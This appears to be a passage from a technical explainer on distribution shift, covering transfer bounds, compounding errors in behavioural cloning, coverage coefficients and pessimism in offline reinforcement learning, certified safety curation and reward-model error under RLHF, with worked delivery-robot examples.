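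Adding rules that can recognise a kerb doesn't improve the bound. One of them is right everywhere, so λ falls to zero. But D rises to 20%, because "always safe" and "safe unless beside a kerb" give the same output on all the training data and different outputs on 20% of deployment starts. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the learner has no reason to prefer the correct one.

An assessor can estimate D from unlabelled starts, by training a classifier to separate the two sets, but λ depends on correct answers in deployment. Estimating D from samples also adds a further term to the bound:

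4 × √((2d × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of unlabelled starts from each distribution, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension d is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For a small class (d = 10), with m = 10,000 and δ = 5%, this term alone is 57 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 60 million starts from each distribution. The bound explains well why transfer fails, but it cannot certify a failure rate near 0.1%.

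### How fast the training data thin out

A learner that knows only that the true function is smooth has to rely on nearby examples. How many it finds depends on how quickly the training data thin out around deployment inputs. Kpotufe and Martinet's transfer exponent, ρ, measures this. Draw a ball of radius r around a deployment input. The exponent is ρ if, for some constant c, every such ball satisfies

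training probability of the ball ≥ c × r^ρ × deployment probability of the ball.

If ρ is 0, training data are scarcer than deployment data by at most a constant factor. If ρ is 1, shrinking the ball tenfold can make training data ten times scarcer relative to deployment data.

A rough calculation shows how the exponent ρ slows learning. Suppose the function changes by at most a constant times r^β over a distance r, where β is between 0 and 1, and the input has d dimensions. Averaging the examples within r of a point gives a squared bias of about r^(2β). If deployment inputs are spread evenly, about n × r^(d+ρ) of the n training examples lie within that distance, so noise contributes about 1/(n × r^(d+ρ)) to the squared error. Choosing r to balance the two gives a squared error of about n^(−2β/(2β+d+ρ)), in which ρ adds to d as if the input had more dimensions.

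For inputs with no upper limit, the transfer exponent is often infinite. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, replaces it with the transfer function, which is the average over deployment inputs of

1 / q(x)^γ,

where q(x) is the density of the training data at x. The average grows when deployment often goes where q is small. The integrability index γ* is the point above which the average becomes infinite, so a small index means a bad shift. When every example comes from training, the mean squared error in deployment is at most about

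n^(−min(γ*, r_β)), where r_β = 2β/(2β + d).

The exponent r_β is the usual rate when nothing has shifted. A shift therefore doesn't slow learning at all until γ* falls below r_β.

Suppose the robot predicts delivery time from its starting distance to the depot, and both mixes of starts follow exponential distributions. The index is then the mean distance in training divided by the mean distance in deployment. With one input and a function of bounded slope, d = 1, β = 1 and r_β = 2/3. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theory gives these figures:

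| Mean distance in deployment, relative to training | Index γ* | Squared error after n examples | Examples for a squared error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2/3 | n^(−2/3) | 1,000 |
| 2 times | 1/2 | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| 3 times | 1/3 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000,000 |

The largest density ratio is infinite in all three rows because the deployment distribution has the longer tail, so the density-ratio bound would give no guarantee. Smoothness makes a useful bound possible, because an example at 900 m provides information about a start at 950 m.

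A few examples from deployment can help a great deal. Write m for their number and s for the index of the deployment distribution measured against itself. If r_β lies between γ* and s, and m lies between n and n^(γ*/s), the squared error is about

n^(−γ*(r_β − s)/(γ* − s)) × m^(−s(γ* − r_β)/(γ* − s)).

For exponential distributions s is 1, so the last row of the table gives n^(−1/6) × m^(−1/2). A million training examples alone give an error of 0.01, and so do 1,000 deployment examples alone. Together they give about 0.003, because the training data determine the function near the depot and the deployment data determine it further out.

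Zamolodtchikov also proves that no method can improve on these exponents across all pairs of distributions with the same indices. The hard cases in that proof are Pareto distributions, whose tails are heavier than exponential ones. The theory excludes normal distributions because their density falls too steeply. The numbers also depend heavily on having one input. With ten inputs, r_β is 1/6, and reaching an error of 0.01 would take about 10¹² examples even without any shift. A neural network that learns from images must be using more structure than smoothness, and these rates don't describe how it behaves beside an unfamiliar kerb.

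Estimating one average, such as the deployment failure rate, is easier than learning a whole function. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, pairs each unlabelled deployment input with its nearest labelled training input and averages the matched labels. With one- or two-dimensional inputs and a function of bounded slope, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n + 1/m, where m is now the number of unlabelled deployment inputs. Viel requires the density ratio to have a finite average over deployment, plus an index of at least 1/2. In many cases this allows deployment to have a heavier tail than training "as long as it is not twice as heavy". Viel also shows that no estimator achieves good rates without some condition of this kind.

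### Why an imitator's errors compound

Behavioural cloning uses recorded demonstrations to train a policy to predict an expert's action from the state. Unlike in ordinary prediction, the policy's actions determine which states it sees next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the resulting total error can grow with the square of the episode's length.

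Let H be the number of steps in an episode and e the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states in the expert's own runs. Write e_t for that chance at step t, so that e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H = H × e. Until the policy first departs from the expert's choice, its run is indistinguishable from one of the expert's. The chance that the first departure comes at step t is therefore at most e_t. After that, the policy may be in states that no demonstration contains, and in the worst case every remaining step is bad. That costs at most H steps, so

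extra bad steps per episode ≤ e₁ × H + e₂ × H + … + e_H × H = e × H².

Suppose the delivery robot makes 200 decisions per episode and differs from a human driver in 0.01% of them. If its mistakes didn't affect later steps, it would average 0.02 bad steps per episode, but the bound allows up to 4.

A three-state example from Ross and Bagnell reaches the bound exactly. In a robot version of it, the expert turns onto the pavement at the first step and stays there. A wrong turn leads into the road. The expert would return from the road at once but never goes there, so the demonstrations never show how to return. An imitator could make the wrong turn in 2% of episodes, drive perfectly on the pavement and never leave the road once in it. In the states the expert visits, it errs only on 2% of first steps, so its measured error averaged over a 200-step episode is 0.01%. But in 2% of its own episodes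 it gets all 200 steps wrong, which averages 4 wrong steps per episode.

One of the two factors of H comes from the 200 chances to leave the expert's path, and the other from the number of steps that can go wrong afterwards. A bound on the rate of failed episodes has only the first factor. The chance of ever leaving the path in an episode is at most e × H, so the policy's failure rate is at most 2 percentage points above the expert's.

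A new mix of starts multiplies e. If no start becomes more than C times as common, then no state in the expert's runs does either, because the density ratio of the starts doesn't grow along an episode. The policy's error on the expert's states is then at most C × e, and

extra bad steps per episode ≤ C × e × H².

C is 20 for the robot, so the bound on bad steps rises from 4 to 80, and the bound on extra failed episodes rises from 2% to 40%. The worst case occurs only if all the mistakes happen in runs that begin from rare starts.

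The shift in the starts happens once, while the policy's mistakes add to the mismatch at every step. If the error rate is the same at each step, the total variation distance between the states in the demonstrations and the states the robot meets after t steps is at most

0.19 + t × e.

The 0.19 comes from the starting states and does not grow during the episode. At an error rate of 0.01% per step, the policy's own errors add 0.02 over a 200-step episode and would take 1,900 steps to reach 0.19. At 1% per step, they would reach it in 19 steps.

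The correction an assessor has to make depends on the evidence. The robot's 10,000 test episodes came from running the policy, so the ten failures already include any compounding, and only the change in starts needs a correction. A vendor who reports 99.99% agreement with human drivers on recorded data has measured e, so both multipliers still apply. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot encounters.

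Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues report in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) that when a policy receives its own previous actions as input, practitioners often see a large gap between its error on held-out data and its performance in use. Drivers rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next, so a driving policy of this kind can score well on recorded data by repeating the previous action, but in use it may repeat its own mistakes.

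### When compounding is milder or worse

The quadratic bound assumes that one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode. Often it can't. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If e is the error rate on the states that the policy itself visits, then

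extra cost ≤ u × H × e.

If a mistake leads to at most u = 5 bad steps, the robot's 0.01% error rate adds at most 0.1 bad steps per episode. If a mistake can get the robot hit by a bus, u can be as large as H, and the bound is again quadratic in H.

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (dataset aggregation) to obtain a low error rate on the states the policy itself visits. Engineers run the learned policy, ask the expert for the right action in each state it visited, add these labels to the dataset and retrain. Their guarantee needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to H. DAgger teaches the robot to leave the road after straying onto it, but doesn't correct for a change in the starting states. If only 1% of the training runs begin from rare starts, the expert labels few states from those runs, and the factor C still applies to the learned policy.

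According to more recent theory, how badly cloning does depends on more than length. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reviews results for discrete states and actions in which a different training loss can remove the harmful dependence on H. For continuous actions, such as steering angles and motor torques, it reports that errors can grow exponentially whatever the learning procedure. For example, a deviation of 1 mm that grows by 5% per step exceeds a metre after 142 steps. The paper's remedies are action chunking, which changes what the policy outputs, and exploratory data collection, which changes the data engineers collect.

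*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) traces much of the dependence on episode length to misspecification, which means that the policy cannot represent the expert's behavior. More examples don't help such a policy, as with the stopping-distance model. In the paper's experiments, policies with a limited view of the state were trained to imitate an expert. Cloning did well on easier simulated bodies, such as a walker, but poorly on a humanoid and a dog, and its losses grew strongly with episode length. Earlier experiments on similar tasks found little such growth when the policies could represent the expert. The paper concludes that misspecification may matter more than a shortage of data.

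Flaws in the demonstrations can also cause errors. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that if the expert's recorded actions contain noise, any method that learns only from a fixed dataset can need an amount of data that grows exponentially with H. Rounding actions, as many robot policies do by choosing from a fixed list of values, is less damaging. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that the rounding error adds to the statistical error and that, in general, H multiplies both. More demonstrations reduce only the statistical error. A policy that is allowed to stop and hand over control can avoid some of these losses, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives guarantees for that case even when the dynamics change arbitrarily.

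### Demonstrations in the wrong proportions

In the quadratic bound, e is measured on the states of the expert's own runs. Real datasets often contain those states in different proportions, for example because a sensor fails in hot weather or engineers record only short segments. This is a pure covariate shift, because the recorded actions are still the expert's. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*.

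The three-state example shows that the bound can fail when the data underrepresents states the expert visits. First steps make up 1/200 of the expert's data, or 0.5%. If the recording system captures them so rarely that they make up only 0.01%, the imitator still takes the wrong turn 2% of the time, but its measured error falls from 0.01% to 0.0002%. Multiplying by H² gives 0.08 bad steps per episode, while the true figure is still 4. Making first steps rarer in the data can bring the measured error arbitrarily close to zero without changing the true loss.

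The density ratio explains the whole discrepancy here. First steps are 50 times as common in the expert's runs as in the data, and 50 × 0.08 = 4. An assessor who knew that ratio could correct the bound, but people who assemble demonstration datasets rarely know it.

Seo and colleagues propose a correction, DrilDICE, that doesn't require the ratio. It searches for the mix of states on which the current policy would imitate the expert worst, then retrains the policy with more weight on those states. Without restrictions, the search would put all the weight on the single worst state, so DrilDICE penalises mixes that differ too much from the data. It also considers only mixes that some policy could produce, which means the time spent in each state must match the chance of starting there plus the flow from other states, with later steps discounted. If the expert's true mix is among the candidates,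 the worst-case error is an upper limit on the policy's error under that mix.

Seo and colleagues first tested DrilDICE in a small grid world with four rooms. In one test they raised the share of data from the third room from 8.9% to 40%. Plain cloning then predicted the expert's action correctly in 26 of that room's 27 states but did worse elsewhere. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100, DrilDICE raised the average score from 88.5 to 95.0. Over the worst quarter of episodes, it raised the average from 55.3 to 80.2, and an assessor who looked only at the overall average would miss most of that improvement.

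Further experiments used three simulated walking and running bodies and varied the proportions of states or actions in the data to create 18 settings. DrilDICE beat plain cloning in all 18 and had the highest score of the six methods in 17. Its average score was 57, against 29 for cloning. A related method without the flow requirement beat cloning in only half of the settings, which suggests that ruling out impossible mixes accounts for much of the gain. Each result is based on five repetitions.

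Another set of tests comes closer to the problem of rare starts. Seo and colleagues drew the examples mostly from early or mostly from late in the expert's runs:

| Simulated body | Cloning, mostly early data | Cloning, mostly late data | DrilDICE, mostly early data | DrilDICE, mostly late data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 31.0 | 26.8 | 45.6 | 34.7 |
| Walker2d | 61.5 | 8.1 | 84.3 | 48.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 72.7 | 2.4 | 77.1 | 5.7 |

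Every episode passes through its early steps, so a policy trained on little data from those steps may never reach the later states that its training data covers well. Scarce early data badly hurt performance for two of the three simulated robots. Reweighting the data with DrilDICE recovered much of the loss for Walker2d but almost none for HalfCheetah, so reweighting is not a dependable substitute for data from near the start.

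DrilDICE also needs at least some data everywhere. Seo and colleagues added one example of every state in the grid world to prevent a support gap, and included some complete runs for the simulated bodies. DrilDICE is supposed to use the distribution of starting states, but the simulated-body datasets contained so few starts that they used an average over all recorded states instead. The experiments varied the mix of training data but not the starts from which the finished policies ran, so they don't show how DrilDICE would perform if the robot's rare starts rose from 1% to 20%.

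## Checking whether an offline dataset covers the deployment starts

A policy that copies an expert can at best match that expert, whereas offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards recorded in a fixed dataset to look for a policy better than the one that produced the data. Improving on the recorded behaviour means departing from it, so the new policy reaches states that the dataset contains rarely or not at all. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a practical bottleneck even when the environment hasn't changed. Starting in new states can make it worse, because the policy may then spend more time in states with little data.

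### Estimating values from recorded steps

Each recorded step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward that a policy can expect if it takes action a now and follows its own rule afterwards. Later rewards count less, by a discount factor γ just below 1 for each step. The values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (average of Q(s′, π(s′)) over the next states s′)

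Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain how fitted-Q methods turn this equation into a series of regressions. The algorithm starts with any guess for Q. It computes a target for each recorded step by adding r to γ times the guessed value at s′, then fits a new function to these targets and repeats. To search for a better policy, it uses the value of the best action at s′ instead of the value of the policy's action.

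The best action at s′ may be one that was never recorded there. Suppose the delivery robot has ten possible actions beside a wet kerb, all equally good, and the dataset contains none of them. If the ten estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest will be about 0.15 too high on average, and the algorithm picks that one. Later rounds carry the error back to every state that leads to the wet kerb. A robot that could practise would discover the error by trying the action, but a fixed dataset has no record of that action to correct the estimate.

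Inflated value estimates occur even when the data include every state and action. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses Q-learning in this easier setting. The main term in its bound on over-estimation is 1/√(1 − γ) times the main term in its bound on under-estimation, or ten times at γ = 0.99. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names extrapolation error as the likely cause when predicted values are very high but the policy performs badly in deployment.

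### The coverage coefficient

Put an estimate f into the Bellman equation in place of Q, and the two sides will differ by some amount at each state and action. Call that amount the mismatch. An algorithm can make the mismatch small on its dataset, but Jiang and Xie show that the error in a policy's estimated value depends on the mismatch where the policy goes:

estimated value − true value = (average mismatch over the policy's visits) / (1 − γ)

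The coverage coefficient C_π connects the two. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the policy visits them and how often the dataset contains them. The mean squared mismatch over the policy's visits is at most C_π times the mean squared mismatch in the data, by the same step that gave the density-ratio bound. An average is also at most the root mean square, so

error in value ≤ √(C_π × mean squared mismatch in the data) / (1 − γ).

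If γ = 0.99, the value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the root-mean-square mismatch in the data is 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01 when the coefficient C_π is 1 and at most 0.045 when it is 20. The mean squared mismatch shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so keeping the error bound fixed requires data in proportion to C_π.

An algorithm that picks the policy with the highest estimated value needs this bound for every policy it considers, because any of them might have the inflated estimate. All-policy coverage means that one limit on the coefficient holds for all of them. Jiang and Xie show how demanding this is with a branching tree in which each path is a different policy. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million paths, so for any dataset, at least one path has a coefficient of a million or more. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, makes a similar point about the game of Go,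 where some policy can reach almost every combination of position and move.

Single-policy coverage requires a bound on the coefficient of only one policy, the one that the learned policy has to match. This is usually the optimal policy, whose coefficient is written C*. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) bases its theory on this weaker condition.

### Three actions at a kerb

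Pessimism makes the weaker condition sufficient. Suppose the robot can reverse, turn or creep forward from a kerb, and the dataset contains these attempts:

| Action | Attempts | Observed success | Lower limit | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 100 | 88% | 74% | 90% |
| Turn | 3 | 100% | 17% | 40% |
| Creep forward | 2,500 | 80% | 77% | 80% |

The lower limits come from Hoeffding's inequality and hold simultaneously for all three actions with 95% confidence. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest observed success rate chooses to turn, because three attempts happened to succeed, and ends up 50 percentage points below the best action. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest lower limit creeps forward and ends up 10 points below.

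Write R for the true success rate, L for the lower limit, a* for the best action and â for the chosen one. Then

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(a*).

The first inequality holds because no true rate is below its lower limit, and the second because â has the highest lower limit. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best action's true rate and its lower limit, which is 16 points here. More data on reversing would tighten this bound, but more data on turning wouldn't, because the three attempts at turning don't appear in it.

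The error bound for a whole policy contains C_π, which is unknown, so we can't compute the bound and subtract it from the policy's estimated value. Jiang and Xie describe an algorithm that avoids this problem. For each policy, it keeps every value function whose mismatch on the data is small enough to be plausible, and scores the policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it. The guarantee contains only the coefficient of the policy to be matched, and the algorithm never has to compute it. If the data don't cover the optimal policy, performance is still guaranteed to be close to that of any policy they do cover.

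### How new starts change the data needed

For a problem with S states and episodes of H steps, where each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the optimal total reward is about

S × H³ × C* / ε²,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) shows that a pessimistic method achieves this and that it matches a lower bound, so no method can do better on every problem of that size. The power of H varies between papers, partly because they count samples and scale rewards differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives H², while *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a bound with H⁶ for an algorithm that doesn't model the dynamics. In all three formulas the data needed grow in proportion to C*.

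C* depends on the start distribution because the states the optimal policy visits depend on where its episodes begin. The policy stays the same, since it is optimal from every starting state. Suppose rare starts make up 1% of episodes in training and 20% in deployment, the best response to any of them is to reverse, and the policy that recorded the data reversed in half of them. Reversals from rare starts then appear in 0.5% of the dataset's episodes. The optimal policy makes them in 1% of episodes under the training mix, a ratio of 2, and in 20% under the deployment mix, a ratio of 40. If 2 was the largest ratio under the training mix, C* rises twentyfold, and so does the amount of data needed for the same accuracy.

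With 1,000 states, 200 steps and an accuracy of 1% of the maximum reward, the formula gives 4 billion episodes at a coefficient of 2 and 80 billion at 40. The 20-fold increase is more informative than the totals. The totals are useless for deciding how much data to collect, because the formula covers the hardest problem of that size and assumes that nothing learned in one state carries over to another.

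The coefficient can rise at most 20-fold, since no state on the route becomes more than 20 times as frequent. It can also rise by less, or even fall. Suppose the coefficient is 50, which is the ratio at a narrow bridge that the optimal policy often crosses but the recorded policy avoided. If only ordinary starts lead to the bridge, its ratio in deployment drops to 0.81 × 50, or about 40, and the coefficient falls to the same value.

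If the manufacturer kept the old mix, it would need 200,000 episodes, twenty times the data, to get 2,000 with rare starts. It could reach the same number by recording 1,900 more episodes with rare starts, which is the argument for choosing training starts deliberately.

A value estimate that was right on average for the old mix of starting states can be wrong for the new one. Jiang and Xie note that accurately estimating value across a different set of starting states requires a dataset covering the episodes that begin in those states.

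### Support gaps and what can bridge them

If deployment includes a start that is missing from the dataset, the coefficient is infinite. Steier concludes that consistent improvement of the policy is then impossible without further assumptions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data in this case.

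The further assumptions usually concern what different states have in common. Suppose the error in the value estimate is proportional to the height of the kerb, and the dataset contains kerbs spread evenly from 0 to 10 cm. A 12 cm kerb lies in a support gap, but its squared error is at most about 4.3 times the average in the data (12² divided by the average squared height, 33.3). Jiang and Xie give the general version for values that are linear in several known features, where the data must vary in every direction that matters but need not contain every state. The coefficient of 4.3 depends on the assumption of proportionality, so it would be badly misleading if the robot's wheels could climb no more than 10 cm.

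*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) shows that coverage can also apply to separate parts of a state. If each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current one, the coefficient only needs to compare how often those parts occur. Data from dry kerbs and wet pavement could then cover a wet kerb, provided rain affects grip on kerbs and pavement in the same way. An assessor would need evidence of this from outside the dataset.

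### When coverage is not enough

Finite coverage doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can learn from the data, even if its function class contains the right answer. Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which fitted Q evaluation diverges despite unlimited data. In a small example with two states, both states lead to the second one and all rewards are zero. The function class has one parameter θ, with value θ in the first state and 2θ in the second, so θ = 0 is exactly right. If the dataset contains both states equally often, each round of least squares multiplies θ by 1.2γ, which is 1.19 at γ = 0.99. An initial error of 0.01 grows to about 55 after 50 rounds.

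The coverage coefficient in this example is at most 2. The failure occurs because the regression targets are the same in both states, while every nonzero function in the class gives the second state twice the value of the first. A class is Bellman complete if, for every function in it, the exact targets computed from that function also belong to it. This condition rules out the failure, but adding functions to a class can break it, so an engineer who switches to a larger neural network may end up further from the guarantee.

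Che collects the known results for problems with linear structure. "Learnable" here means that the data needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem:

| What the function class can represent | Coverage | Data must be whole episodes? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of every policy | All-policy | No | No |
| Values of every policy | All-policy | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman complete | All-policy | No | Yes |
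| Values of one policy | Single-policy | Yes | No |
| Transitions and rewards linear in known features | Single-policy | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in whether the dataset preserves complete episodes. A manufacturer that stores shuffled single steps to save space may lose the episode structure that makes learning possible.

Conservative Q-learning and similar algorithms estimate the optimal value function, Q*, pessimistically from partial data. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved that three conditions together are not enough: the function class contains Q*, it is Bellman complete, and the data cover the optimal policy. This combination is the most relevant to practice, and whether it was enough had been an open question until recently.

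Their counterexample is like a robot at a junction with two exits. The better exit gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to one of many side streets in district B. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a side street in district A. Every street leads to its district's depot, where the robot chooses among three actions. At depot B, the recorded action gives a reward of 1. At depot A, the recorded action gives 0, one unrecorded action gives 1, and the other gives −2.

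The best possible reward from any street is 1, so the value function is the same in both districts and can't be used to tell them apart. The dataset consists of single steps. Some records contain an exit and the street it leads to, and others contain a street and the depot it leads to, but with enough streets, the same street is unlikely to appear in both kinds of record. The learner has to find a street that does, which takes about √S records, or tell the exits apart by their rewards, which takes about 1/Δ². Until then it must guess, and a random guess loses about half a point on average out of 1.5. In most earlier theory, confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ loses only about Δ.

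The coverage coefficient is at most 2 and the class contains only four functions, so neither poor coverage nor a large class explains the difficulty. Data from whole episodes would solve this simple version, because each episode shows where an exit leads. Liu and colleagues extend it to a longer problem in which the number of episodes needed can still grow exponentially with H until it reaches the smaller of √S and 1/Δ².

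Their analysis also identifies three ways to avoid the lower bound. If the best action beats the next best by a clear margin in every state, a limited amount of data is enough, though the amount grows as the margin shrinks. For continuous actions such as steering angles, it can be enough that the value falls steeply on either side of the best action. A penalty for departing from a reference policy also works, but the guarantee then applies to the reward minus the penalty. All three also require a condition that makes the values estimable, such as Bellman completeness.

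Liu and colleagues also found that "pessimism" means two different things in this literature. Suppose the data are consistent with two possibilities. In the first, action x gives a reward of 1 and y gives 0. In the second, x gives 0.49 and y gives 0.51. One procedure compares the guaranteed minimum of each action and chooses x, which is at most 0.02 worse than y. Methods based on Q* often select the most pessimistic value function first and then act on it. Here they select the second possibility, because its best reward is only 0.51, and so choose y, which could be 1 worse than x. An assessor who reads that a policy is pessimistic should find out which procedure produced it.

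Another approach is to learn a model of the dynamics. Uehara and Sun's algorithm keeps every model that fits the data well enough and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. If the class of models contains the true dynamics, single-policy coverage is sufficient and Bellman completeness is unnecessary. This is consistent with the lower bound because the amount of data needed grows with the complexity of the class, and a class that allowed every possible assignment of streets to districts would be enormous.

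### Harm has to be in the objective

A pessimistic algorithm chooses the policy with the highest lower bound on expected reward, so it guards against collisions only if the reward penalises them. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward for each delivery and no penalty for hitting a pedestrian. One policy delivers 95% of parcels and has a collision in 3% of episodes, and another delivers 90% and has a collision in 0.1%. If the data cover both policies well, the algorithm chooses the first. Better coverage of a dangerous policy makes the algorithm more likely to choose it, because the lower bound on that policy's reward is higher.

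Safe offline reinforcement learning assigns each step a cost as well as a reward, and maximises reward while keeping the expected total cost within a set limit. A cautious algorithm uses an upper bound on cost and a lower bound on reward. The guarantees still depend on coverage. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) assumes that the data cover an optimal policy and that the algorithm knows an upper bound on C*. The expected cost, like a failure rate, also depends on how often deployment begins in each state.

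### What Certified Safety Curation certifies

Often nobody can write down a trustworthy cost for every step. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) instead uses two simpler kinds of judgement. A labeller picks the safer clip in each pair of short clips and, for 200 randomly chosen episodes, records whether the total cost exceeded the budget. A model trained on the comparisons scores every state, and an episode's score is the average over its states. The method selects the episodes that score above a threshold and trains a policy to imitate them.

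The procedure uses the 200 labels to set the threshold. It starts with the top 15% of episodes by score and tests whether the labels rule out an unsafe fraction above 25%. About 30 of the labelled episodes fall in that group, and in a large dataset the test passes if at most four of them are unsafe. The procedure then lowers the threshold and tests again, stopping at the first failure and certifying the last selection that passed. If the first test fails, it returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified. The chance that it certifies a selection with more than 25% unsafe episodes is at most 10%.

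The certificate covers the composition of the training set. It doesn't bound the cost of the policy trained on that set, which Haroon and Fleming measured separately on 15 simulated tasks:

| Task | Cost budget | Cost after imitating all data | Cost after curation | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 106 | 3 | Yes |
| Walker2d | 20 | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Ant | 20 | 175 | 1 | No |
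| Hopper | 20 | 131 | 3 | No |
| Swimmer | 20 | 92 | 59 | No |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 22.4 | 7.9 | Yes |
| CarGoal2 | 25 | 38.5 | 19.4 | No |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 36.9 | 8.7 | Yes |
| PointGoal2 | 25 | 76.6 | 20.8 | No |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 50.9 | 14.3 | No |
| PointButton2 | 25 | 66.6 | 28.4 | No |
| CarButton1 | 25 | 43.4 | 14.6 | No |
| CarButton2 | 25 | 45.2 | 19.1 | No |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 156 | 17.5 | No |
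| PointCircle2 | 25 | 158.8 | 87.2 | No |

After curation, the policy's average cost was within budget on 12 tasks, compared with two when it imitated the whole dataset. Only four of the 12 had a certificate, so a refusal to certify doesn't mean that the policy is unsafe. A mostly safe training set doesn't make a policy safe either. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, yet the policy's cost was almost three times the budget. On PointButton2 and PointCircle2, policies exceeded the budget even when they imitated only episodes known to be within it.

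The 10% limits the chance that a run of the procedure issues a wrong certificate, not the share of issued certificates that are wrong. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the random draw of labels many times, Ant passed in fewer than 1% of draws, and all of those certificates were wrong. The share of wrong certificates is at most 10% divided by the chance of certifying, which is 20% for a task that passes half the time. The method estimates the chance of certifying from the same 200 labels.

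Certified data can also help other algorithms. Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT, a method that uses the true cost of every step, on certified selections from the four tasks. All 36 runs stayed within budget, whereas CDT trained on the full data had exceeded it by nearly 50% on the two navigation tasks. All the judgements came from the benchmark's own cost function, so nobody has yet shown that human labellers would do as well.

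For the delivery robot, an unsafe fraction of 25% is far above a failure rate of 0.1%. Certifying 0.1% at the same confidence would take about 2,300 labelled episodes in the top group, all of them safe, or about 15,000 labels in total. The certificate also limits only the average, so every selected run from a rare kind of start, such as a kerb, could be unsafe. The selection may even reduce coverage. If states near a kerb score as dangerous, runs that begin there score low, and the filter removes the examples most needed for deployment.

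### Coverage for reward models

The same coefficient applies to language models. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. The prompt is the starting state and the reply is the policy's sequence of actions. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound how far the reward model can be wrong on average about the replies that the trained model produces:

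error in average reward ≤ √(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training data)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new prompt-reply pairs from those in the training data. The factor √(1 + χ²) is at most the product of a prompt factor and a reply factor. This product separates the change in starts from the change in policy.

Suppose medical questions made up 1% of the prompts that people labelled but make up 20% in use. These proportions are the same as in the robot example, so χ² is again 3.65 and the prompt factor is √4.65, or about 2.2. If the reward model's root-mean-square error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, its average error could be as high as 0.11 from the change in prompts alone. If training also raises the share of some type of reply from 1% to 30%, the reply factor is about 3.1. With both changes, the average error could be as high as 0.33, and a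 developer might mistake that error for real improvement.

The bound is limited in practice because its last factor compares the reward model with the true reward, which usually can't be recovered from pairwise preferences. It is also infinite if the trained model's replies fall in a support gap. The bound is still useful for planning tests. Tang and colleagues conclude that if every reply takes the same compute to generate, the bound is tightest with one reply to each of many prompts. Repeating a prompt makes the result for that prompt more precise but doesn't cover the prompts left out.

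### What an assessor can compute

C* depends on the optimal policy and the dynamics, neither of which an assessor knows. But if the coefficient compares policy and dataset separately at each step, as in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, the start records alone give a minimum for it. At the first step, the probability of a state-action pair is the state's start probability times the probability of choosing that action there. Action probabilities sum to 1 for both the policy and the dataset, so in each start state the policy must choose at least one action at least as often as the dataset does. The coefficient of any policy is therefore at least the largest density ratio of the starts. For the delivery robot it is at least 20, whatever the optimal policy is, but no similar calculation gives a maximum.

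For later steps, Steier recommends proxies such as estimated density ratios and leverage scores, which measure how unusual an input's features are relative to the dataset. Computing confidence intervals for these estimates is still an open problem when the policy uses function approximation, so a pass or fail result based on the estimates has no known error rate.

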